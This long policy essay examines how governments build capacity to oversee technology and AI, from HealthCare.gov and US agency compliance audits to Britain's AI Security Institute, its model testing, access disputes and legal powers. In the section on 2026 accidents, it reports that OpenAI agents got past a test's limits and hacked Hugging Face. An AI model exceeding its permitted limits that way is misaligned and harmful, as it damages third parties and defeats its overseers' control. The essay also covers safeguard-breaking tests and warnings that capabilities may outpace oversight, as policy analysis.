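President Obama's health reform depended on HealthCare.gov, a website where people could buy insurance. It opened on 1 October 2013 and barely worked. Officials' notes recorded six enrolments on the first day. Dozens of contractors had built the parts, and the federal agency in charge had nobody with both the skill and the authority to make the parts work together. That autumn a small group of engineers, several from Silicon Valley companies, joined the contractors and worked through the faults. By December most visitors could use the site, and by the following spring more than five million people had chosen a plan through it. In 2014 the government hired such people directly into two new teams, the US Digital Service at the White House and 18F at the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing.

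Britain had founded a similar body, the Government Digital Service, in 2011, after a series of expensive failures, including a national patient records system. Its staff replaced hundreds of government websites with a single one, GOV.UK. They could also block other departments' spending on technology, which probably mattered as much as their programming. But the service's identity-checking system, GOV.UK Verify, had fewer than four million users in early 2019, against a target of 25 million by 2020, and the government closed it in 2023.

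The UK Vaccine Taskforce is the usual British example of fast government action. The government set it up in April 2020, a few weeks into the first Covid lockdown, and soon appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent her career investing in drug companies, to run it. She reported directly to the prime minister. The taskforce ordered several vaccines before knowing whether they would work, and accepted that it would lose money on some of them. British hospitals began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, ahead of the United States and the European Union. Ministers later modelled their 2023 AI taskforce on it.

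The government wanted to buy what the vaccine makers were selling, so money could settle most disagreements. An AI company gains much less from letting officials look for faults in its product. Ministers also accepted risks during the pandemic that they would normally refuse, which a permanent regulator cannot do. By the end of 2022, ministers had moved the Vaccine Taskforce's work to other bodies.

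### How the choice of cases decides the verdict

The best-known cases of governments handling technology became famous because something went very badly or very well. Pessimists can accurately cite the closure of OTA, the 737 MAX and HealthCare.gov on its first day, while optimists can just as accurately cite OTA's reports, GOV.UK, the vaccines and HealthCare.gov two months later. Both sides rarely mention an inspectorate that has done routine work competently for fifty years.

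The technology chosen for comparison also affects what kind of regulation seems to fit AI. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines and argued that no developed country would consider doing without a medicines regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A medicines regulator approves each product before it goes on sale, so accepting the comparison goes some way towards accepting a single AI regulator with the same power. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) compared AI to electricity, because it can raise productivity in almost every industry. That comparison suggests having many regulators, each watching how its own industry uses AI, and the regulators at the 2026 hearing made a similar argument against a single AI regulator.

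Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing their questions in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *New rules?* (2024) applied the same five questions to three other regulatory regimes, including what the rules were for, who bore the cost of complying and how limits on access had affected research. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show how often governments fail to build a regime, because all three cases are regimes that exist.

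When the law gives agencies a fixed set of duties, counting how many they met is safer than relying on examples, because the count covers every duty, including those nobody would think to cite.

### The first American AI duties

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined whether US federal agencies had done what three measures required of them. A 2019 executive order directed agencies to promote AI research and plan how they would regulate AI. A December 2020 order set principles for the government's own use of AI and directed agencies to publish lists of those uses. The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for guidance and specialist staff. All three measures had the force of law. The study did not assess whether they were wise.

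The researchers split the three texts into 45 requirements. Between late October and mid-November 2022 they searched public records for evidence on each one, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague. They could confirm that agencies had carried out only about 27 per cent of the requirements. (The paper gives the number as 11, but its other figures imply 12.) Agencies had missed the deadline for seven more. For the other 26, more than half, the researchers could not tell from public records whether agencies had done what was required.

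By late 2022, agencies had met none of the four requirements in the Act that carried a deadline. One required the government's personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed, but the office had not produced the estimate. Much of what agencies did finish was late. For example, the White House budget office issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline.

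That guidance told agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan by May 2021. The researchers identified 41 agencies that the duty probably covered, and found plans from five. The Department of Health and Human Services had published a thorough plan that listed 11 statutes letting it regulate AI and four new regulatory actions it intended to take. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, had not published a plan.

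The lists of AI uses were little better. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 76 per cent had not published one. Many of them might have had no AI to report, but an earlier survey had found AI in use at 49 of the 220, and 47 per cent of those had published no list. Some of the published lists had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection did not list the facial recognition system it used on travellers, although it had built a public website about it.

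### What the audit could not see

The researchers used only public documents, so the 27 per cent is a minimum, because agencies may have done more without announcing it. This matters less for plans and lists, which agencies had a duty to publish. The researchers also had to work out for themselves which agencies had to produce plans. They asked a member of the committee responsible but got no answer. Their count gives trivial and vital requirements the same weight. They had few comparable studies of other subjects, so agencies may miss deadlines just as often on work unrelated to AI.

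Lawrence and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to a lack of capacity, meaning too few staff, too little expertise and weak leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They did not rule out other causes. President Trump issued the second order after he had lost the 2020 election, and officials may have expected it to end with his presidency. Agencies may also have neglected duties that seemed far from their main work.

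Many agencies had apparently been able to comply all along. The researchers released their findings in December 2022, and before the paper appeared the following summer, at least eight agencies, including the Department of Transportation, had published a list of AI uses or an explanation for not having one. The agencies are unlikely to have gained new expertise in those few months, so it is more likely that someone senior had started asking for the list.

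*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It examined the duties that followed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for complying with new rules on its own use of AI. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86 per cent) had published a plan or a statement that they used no AI, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier plans. The two figures cover different duties, and the 86 per cent excludes small agencies, so the true improvement was probably smaller. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also checked 13 requirements of the Biden order and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them.

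The agencies had put much less money and staff behind these plans. Wang and colleagues identified 80 chief AI officers, of whom 89 per cent already had another main job and only one came from outside government. About two-thirds of agencies asked Congress for no money specifically for AI. The Department of Defense requested $435 million to support its chief AI officer, while the other agencies that requested money for this purpose asked for $270,000 on average. Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 25 reported writing guidance for staff on generative AI, but only nine explained how they would put safeguards into practice.

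By 2025 many more agencies were reporting their uses of AI. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, five times as many as two years before. President Trump had revoked the Biden order, but his budget office kept the chief AI officers and the lists. It also required agencies to describe the tests, monitoring and appeals for any "high-impact" use, meaning one that is the main basis for an important decision. Agencies left out some of this information for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation. Neither the public nor Congress could tell whether an agency had skipped a test or had run it without recording it.

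### Pahlka's cascade of rigidity

Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, doubts that more rules and better compliance would make government more capable. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) argues that a sensible instruction is applied more rigidly as it passes down a bureaucracy, until it does harm. Her main example is a law on the security of federal computer systems. It gives software teams a list of about 300 protective measures, called controls, and a competent team should be able to choose the ones that suit its system. In practice, she writes, teams routinely have to implement all 300.

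A team draws up a good security plan that leaves out 35 controls because they are irrelevant to its software. Managers at several levels must approve the software before it can go live. Few of them know enough to judge whether the team was right, so they would have to trust people who work far away in an unfamiliar field. Compliance officers are rewarded for keeping the agency out of trouble, and they know that if hackers get in, people will care only that the team left the controls out, not why. Since a single objection can stop approval, the team implements every control. This can add months or even years to the work, and it takes time away from testing, which would have done more for security.

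Everyone in this chain obeys the law and acts reasonably. But each person makes the choice that is easiest to defend afterwards, and by the time the instruction reaches the programmers, they no longer have the discretion Congress allowed them.

Pahlka finds the same pattern in hiring. In 2017 a Defense Department technology team ran a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. Federal hiring rules exist to prevent favouritism, and many agencies take this to mean that only personnel staff may assess applications. The official who read Cable's application did not recognise the programming tools it listed and rejected him. When the team intervened, Cable was advised to sell computers in a shop for a few years and then apply again. He eventually got the job after increasingly senior officials stepped in,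 so rules meant to prevent favouritism had left him dependent on help from insiders.

She feared that the Biden order's safeguards, which included consulting the public and letting people opt out of decisions made by AI, would become rigid in the same way. The postal service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and a literal reading might have required it to let people opt out of that too. Consultation could take years if agencies followed the usual federal rulemaking process, and the technology would be out of date long before they finished. She had already seen a milder case, in which an official responsible for health data told researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms", a word that covers almost any calculation by computer.

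The later figures only partly support her. Agencies reported many more uses of AI in both 2024 and 2025, which would be unlikely if the safeguards had blocked adoption, although clearer instructions explain some of the increase. They also put high-impact systems into operation without completing the required paperwork. But Brookings did find a culture of caution among federal technologists, and nearly 60 per cent of the uses for which it had information had not got beyond a pilot. It seems agencies can be rigid about some rules and careless about others, perhaps depending on whether anyone has to sign before the work can go ahead.

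Pahlka was writing about the government's own use of AI, but a regulator of AI companies could have the same problem. Officials who must defend every decision would be tempted to hold developers to a fixed list of tests. The list would soon go out of date, and an examiner who noticed a new danger would have nowhere on it to record it.

### Hiring AI experts and losing them

Pahlka's remedy is to employ capable people and give them room to use their judgment. The Biden order had also begun a drive to hire such people, and the personnel office let agencies skip some of the usual steps in hiring AI specialists. The government expected to bring in about 250 people by the summer of 2024 and 500 more by September 2025. According to Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, Angelica Quirarte, who recruited for the drive, said she had helped hire about 250 people in less than a year.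 The first target was therefore within reach, even though industry paid much higher salaries.

In September 2024 Pahlka nevertheless called the results "middling". She did not think pay was the main obstacle, because agencies mostly needed people who could apply existing models, and far more people could do that than could build one. She thought the larger problem was that many agencies had handed so much work to contractors that they no longer knew what they would use AI for. During the pandemic she had worked with California's unemployment office, where none of the 5,000 employees understood how the computer systems fitted together. Many did understand the contract for a replacement, which the office had been trying to buy for eleven years.

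The new Trump administration then undid most of the hiring. From early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk, dismissed many federal workers. It began with those who were easiest to dismiss, including people still on probation, which left the recently hired AI specialists exposed. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) adds that the cuts also reached technologists who had spent years modernising government systems. The administration closed 18F and turned the US Digital Service into a home for DOGE, about eleven years after the two teams had grown out of the rescue of HealthCare.gov.

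In April 2025 Quirarte estimated that about 10 per cent of the people she had helped to hire were still in government. There is no official count, and she was not a neutral source, having resigned after 23 days under the new administration. But other former officials told Bennett that most of the AI experts had gone. Even if the true figure were 30 per cent, the government would have lost most of a year's recruits.

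The administration still wanted such people. In the same month its budget office told agencies to recruit staff with experience of building and running AI systems. In December 2025 it launched the Tech Force, which brings mostly early-career technologists into government for two years. It aimed to hire 1,000 in the first group. By May 2026 it had hired about 200, but only ten had started work. One department's technology chief complained that onboarding took too long. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 were at work in mid-November, half the target. NOTUS reports that the renamed Digital Service was also recruiting again.

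The Tech Force already has more people than the first wave of the Biden drive, though it hires engineers of many kinds. But its members will start to leave in 2028 unless agencies find permanent posts for them, and a two-year term gives an employee little time to learn how an agency works. Higher salaries and faster hiring would help a government that struggles to attract experts, but would do little if it then dismisses them. Applicants who remember the 2025 dismissals may want some assurance that they will not be repeated.

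### Britain's existing regulators

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of Britain's AI policy, describes how the government had decided against a new AI regulator by 2022 and wanted existing bodies to supervise AI where people used it, with a light touch. The equality regulator would deal with a biased hiring program, and the medicines regulator with software that reads scans. The difficulty was that dozens of bodies had to learn enough about AI at roughly the same time.

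The government asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, whether regulators could handle AI. The institute's 2022 report, *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and found "significant readiness gaps" in individual skills, in how regulators were organised and in how they coordinated with each other. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers also set out to survey every regulator in the country, but had to compile their own list because no single one existed. The list ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which oversees people who shoe horses.

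Interviews like these have a weakness, because a regulator that wants a bigger budget has reason to stress what it lacks. But the staff also blamed their own senior leaders, which would not help anyone get more money. The researchers proposed a shared pool of experts for all regulators, run by an independent and respected centre of AI research. The Turing Institute fits that description well and could benefit from the proposal, but that does not make it a bad idea. A small regulator may need to borrow a machine-learning team for a month, even though it will never need one full-time.

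In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' skills and their ability to spot AI risks, as PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024) reported. This was a tenth of the Frontier AI Taskforce's initial budget, and it had to serve many more organisations. In May the House of Commons science committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" and asked the next government to provide enough for the task, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024). techUK, which represents technology companies, noted that the medicines regulator had about three full-time-equivalent staff working on AI in medical devices and expected to have 7.5 a year later.

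In a statement from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, its chair, Greg Clark, praised the "talented group of expert advisers in Whitehall" that the government had assembled. But ministers had hired specialists for the centre of government and left the bodies with legal powers short of them. People with a complaint about an unfair dismissal or a refused loan would have to go to one of those bodies.

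In January 2025, the next government agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). Nineteen months later, its AI minister was still defending voluntary testing.

Regulators testified to Parliament's human rights committee in February 2026, at the hearing where Baroness Chakrabarti spoke about medicines. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said a lack of resources was the greatest obstacle to regulating AI. Her commission's budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35 per cent cut. The regulators thought existing equality law covered most discrimination by AI, so they needed money more than new powers. Computer Weekly reported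 that they mostly reacted to complaints and had little time to look for problems themselves. None of the three bodies at the hearing could refuse approval to a new AI product.

Ministers have also written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on its progress every year, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*. American agencies received much the same instruction in 2020. A regulator with three specialists may not be able to carry out the plan it publishes.

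## How Britain built an AI testing institute inside government

The best example for those who think governments can build expertise in AI is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to run its predecessor, the government's AI taskforce, the department that housed the taskforce had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Less than three years later, about a hundred people worked at AISI, and Anthropic was letting them test a model it had decided not to release to the public.

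### Hogarth's measure of state capacity

Hogarth answered the sceptics in his first progress report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published that September. He quoted Eric Schmidt's remark in May that there was "no one in the government who could get it right", and replied that this "cannot be true" if society was to cope with such rapid progress. This argument is weak, because Schmidt's claim could be true even if the consequences were disastrous.

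Hogarth proposed measuring state capacity by the total number of years his researchers had spent working on frontier AI. In June the department had three years of experience, all of it Rajkumar's. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had more than 50 years. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, Hogarth (2023) announced in his second report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, that the research team had tripled in size and had 150 years of experience. In the third report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) called the measure "our core KPI" (key performance indicator) and put it at 168 years in January.

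The measure's one real strength is that a department cannot raise it by moving generalists between offices. It rises only when people who have worked on advanced AI agree to join, and Schmidt thought the government lacked such people. The starting point was so low that almost any hiring would have looked dramatic, but 150 years of experience is still a lot.

However, the total doesn't show how the experience was spread. The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024, and if the 168 years were all theirs, they averaged about seven years each, which suggests a fairly senior team. The total also doesn't show whether their knowledge is current. It rises by a year annually for every researcher who stays, even if the newest methods are by then used only at companies they have left. Some of the experience was also available only part-time or temporarily. Yarin Gal, the first research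 director, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped to plan the research, returned to university work after about six months.

More importantly, the measure covers only one of the six parts of state capacity, and only partly. It leaves out the biologists and intelligence officers whom weapons tests also require. It also doesn't measure access to models. The team had 150 years of experience but no legal right to see an unreleased model, and the number would have been the same if the companies had refused to show it anything.

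*Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary. It described three methods: automated tests that put hundreds of questions to a model, sessions in which specialists tried to get dangerous help from it, and experiments that measured whether people with access to a model did better at potentially harmful tasks than people without it. The institute also gave away Inspect, its software for running such tests, and other governments and some of the leading developers adopted it. Their choice is evidence of the institute's competence, because they had no reason to flatter the British government.

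### Why researchers took the jobs

The taskforce was competing for staff with the richest employers in technology, and it had only months to prepare for a summit. Political backing helped it move quickly. Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as to the department's secretary of state, much as the head of the Vaccine Taskforce had reported to Boris Johnson. Ilott, who ran the civil service side, had led the prime minister's domestic private office in Downing Street. The usual rules still applied. The Treasury controlled the taskforce's spending as it did the rest of the department's, and appointments had to comply with the ordinary policy on conflicts of interest. But officials are probably less inclined to delay approving an unusual appointment when the prime minister is waiting for the result. Jennifer Pahlka gives an example of what can happen without such attention, in which the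 Pentagon nearly failed to hire the winner of a hacking contest.

Hogarth also wanted government researchers to have the resources they would have had at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Few specialists will leave a company for a job where they can only read about the newest models. The companies had promised the taskforce "deep model access", and a data science team in Downing Street helped provide computing power. The taskforce also supported work on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol.

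An advisory board of AI researchers and national security officials lent the new body credibility. The researchers included Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended, and Yoshua Bengio. The officials included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser.

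The taskforce relied on partner organisations for expertise it could not hire in time. Its early partners included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR and reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. By February 2024 there were more than 20 partner organisations.

Early recruits made later hiring easier. While Hogarth and Rajkumar were hiring in July 2023, one candidate told them they might find some good people but would never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director seven months later, by which time Leung had come from OpenAI.

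Pay was an obstacle to recruitment. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* article from the spring of 2026, reports that staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many had turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies, and some called the job a "tour of duty". The staff included Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco and led the team that tries to break models' safeguards.

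Matching industry salaries matters less than paying enough for a specialist to live comfortably in London while doing work they think is important. Evidently, enough specialists accept those terms to staff an institute of a hundred. A regulator with several hundred specialists would also have to recruit people who are less willing to take a tenfold pay cut.

### Money, staff and departures

The institute had £360 million in government backing by the spring of 2026, which made it larger and better funded than its American counterpart. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems, conduct research and develop technical standards. That increase is twelve times what ministers had offered Britain's existing regulators in 2024 to prepare for AI. The AI Security Institute also funds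 outside research, and puts its grant funding at more than £15 million.

Ministers sometimes quote a larger figure. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the autumn Budget allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Most of this must be for other bodies, since the institute's share in the Treasury's announcement was £120 million.

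Turnover is easiest to see among the institute's leaders. Hogarth announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by the following February she was no longer going to fill that post. The institute still hoped to work with her. Ilott was director in November 2024. In May 2026 Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, was interim director, and by November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were sharing the job. Leung, who had helped to found the institute and build its research, gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

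These changes do not show the turnover rate among researchers, but a workforce on tours of duty is bound to keep losing people. The institute has survived the loss of its founders, a change of governing party, a change of prime minister, a new name and a move between departments. Most of the American AI specialists hired under President Biden did not last through one change of president. Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July 2026, has publicly credited the former Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak with founding the institute and called it a global asset.

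Hiring from industry puts independence at risk. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, and he sold his stake after taking the government job to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the spring of 2026 its value was heading for $900 billion, so he gave up a large potential gain.

People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, formerly vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and Sunak's representative for the summit, accepted what the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, described as a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford did not run the institute, but if officials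 come to expect jobs at the companies they deal with, rules on selling shares will not be enough to keep them independent.

The government has also accepted an offer from OpenAI and Anthropic of up to £200 million in credits for using their models at a new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the £100 million that the Treasury is putting in. The lab is separate from AISI and will look for biological threats rather than test the companies' products. But ministers will find it a little harder to challenge a developer that is helping to pay for one of their flagship laboratories.

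### What the companies let the institute see

The institute's powers have not grown with its staff. It is still not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model, and its researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. They can observe what a finished model does and try to make it misbehave, but they cannot as easily tell why a safeguard works or whether it will hold in the next version. For instance, a developer knows whether it removed dangerous material from the training data or only taught the model to refuse questions about it, but the two may look alike to an outsider until someone finds a way around the refusal.

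The public sees even less, because the institute publishes research but shares much of its work only with certain companies and government agencies. Releasing detailed results could help criminals, but the secrecy means voters have to take a lot on trust, including whether a company fixed the faults the institute found.

It is therefore hard to measure how far the companies have kept their 2023 promises. According to Hogarth's third report, nine companies agreed at Bletchley to tests before and after release, a count that presumably treats Google and Google DeepMind as one. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release, though the report does not name the companies that made them. In November it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the developers that had worked with it. It had evaluated 16 models by then, but that total does not show how many were tested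 before release, because the institute also tests models already on the market. Checking whether the nine companies kept their word would require a list of every important model they released and whether the institute tested it before release.

Three of the most important developers did much more than the loose wording agreed at Bletchley required. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published findings six days later. An institute without expertise would probably not have been given access, or been able to use it so quickly.

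This access stopped in late September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them. The Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". The United States had itself joined the Bletchley statement on testing.

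The White House may not have been the only cause. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A day after the news broke, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the American government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days between the report of the request and the report of its withdrawal. Even an interruption that short could delay testing until after a model's release, because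 companies set their own release dates. The institute did not cause the interruption and could not have ended it by hiring more researchers.

### The argument over legal powers

Ministers had meant to deal with this weakness. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would help to give it "the power and independence" it needed. A law would not necessarily provide both. It can make an institute permanent and protect it from ministers without letting it demand anything from companies, and it can give powers over companies to another body. AISI has no such powers at present, and because it also has no legal protection, ministers could move it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 by announcing a reorganisation.

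The government then said little more about the plan. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark restated the policy of leaving most AI to existing regulators. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the exchange. When a peer asked in October about binding regulatory functions, another minister, Baroness Lloyd, repeated the principle in an answer also on Parallel Parliament. That principle is reasonable for hiring software, but it does not help much with a model that is dangerous before anyone has bought it.

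Accidents in the summer of 2026 brought the subject up again. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about several such cases, including one that AISI itself had reported. In her letter, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what companies had to report after such incidents.

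In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises the institute's work and says that voluntary cooperation made it possible. But the committee argues that such cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. In such a disagreement, the developer's opinion prevails because the developer decides whether to release the model. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, check safety claims independently and stop a deployment.

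By then the government had moved in this direction. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", though he was still only asking developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Within days the government had proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was nearly through Parliament. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and punish companies that refused. A company could come under the law because a British power station or data centre used its model.

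Smith objects that Parliament would have only about a day to examine such broad powers. Her larger objection is that Britain has no general-purpose frontier model of its own and depends on foreign ones, including for defence against hackers. That same week, someone had used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs perhaps 70 per cent of websites. She argues that if regulation makes developers slower to offer their best models in Britain, British companies will patch their systems after everyone else. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union.

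Those figures give her argument only modest support. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so something else must explain the 7 per cent of releases delayed there. Even if the EU's AI Act accounts for the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it affected about four releases in a hundred. The percentages also measure when customers get a model, not whether a government may test it first. Smith could fairly answer that an average is irrelevant, because a few weeks without the one model that finds a critical flaw might do more harm than all the other delays together.

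The institute's working relationship with developers is a further reason for caution. When Davies's team breaks a model's safeguards, it tells the company, which tries to repair them and reports back. If testing were compulsory, a company might hand over only what the law required, and do so through its lawyers. But testing gives companies the work of scarce specialists and some warning of embarrassing failures. They would still have these reasons to cooperate if the law required them to take part, just as banks still talk to supervisors who have powers over them.

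Parliament could also keep the institute as a scientific adviser and give the powers to a separate regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's summer proposal allowed. This would make the testers look only slightly less like police, because the regulator would need the institute's findings and developers would soon realise that whatever they showed one body could reach the other.

September's interruption showed that goodwill is an unreliable basis for access, but a British law would not have removed the White House's request. It would have left OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between two governments, and the American one can do far more to them. The committee itself notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could threaten to keep a model off its market, but doing so would also hurt British users. Legal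 powers would be most useful when a company refuses access for its own reasons and its home government has no preference.

To make the institute less dependent on early access to models, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it set requirements for private firms that test AI, help the public sector choose among those firms, and research how countries could verify each other's claims about AI. Britain might be accepted as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. They also warn that the institute could spread its technical staff too thin. Their proposals make sensible use of a skilled organisation, but they would not replace early access, because a tester that has to wait for the public release learns what a model can do no sooner than the criminals who use it.

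The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had still not become law at the end of November. The institute was working on the same voluntary basis as in 2023.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November the two directors wrote to the prime minister about the direction of AI as a whole. AISI published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham had already read parts of it aloud to a committee of senior MPs, prompted by a question from Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript.

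The directors told Burnham that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which could lead to significant harm. They also wrote that current safety techniques have serious limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

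That article also attributes to the letter the statement that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says these words as his own comment after the quotation has ended. The difference matters a little, because the directors hedged nearly everything they wrote and the prime minister's version is more definite. His office wrote in its press release that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

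The letter is a considerable achievement as advice from a body that grew from a single researcher. It went directly to the head of government, made clear what its writers did not know, and was public within about a day. In 2023 ministers had to rely largely on the companies to tell them what was coming. But the danger the letter describes is developing inside the companies, in training and research that the institute has no right to inspect. Byrne pointed out to Burnham that Anthropic had recently removed much of the evidence from an outside evaluator's report on this subject, and asked whether the companies would really accept more openness. Burnham replied that he had been talking to them and that even some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene.

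Burnham proposed four principles for an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should report risks and incidents promptly, and independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should be able to check how they manage the risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's help to other countries, and offered the companies independent evaluations of their models, which they could decline.

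## How the United States has funded, staffed and directed its AI testing centre

The United States announced its AI testing institute a day before Britain launched one. The two had much the same job, and both depended on companies' goodwill. By 2026 the British institute had about a hundred people, while the American one had between 20 and 30. That year the American institute also lost two directors within about three months, stopped publishing its test results and took its third name. Most of the companies that build frontier AI are American, so a national shortage of expertise can't explain the difference between the two institutes.

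### The first two years

The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, the federal standards agency, but no statute established it. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised President Biden on economic policy, became its first director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who was on the British taskforce's advisory board, joined that spring to lead its work on safety.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements were firmer than anything in the Bletchley statement. But they did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they left out the other frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

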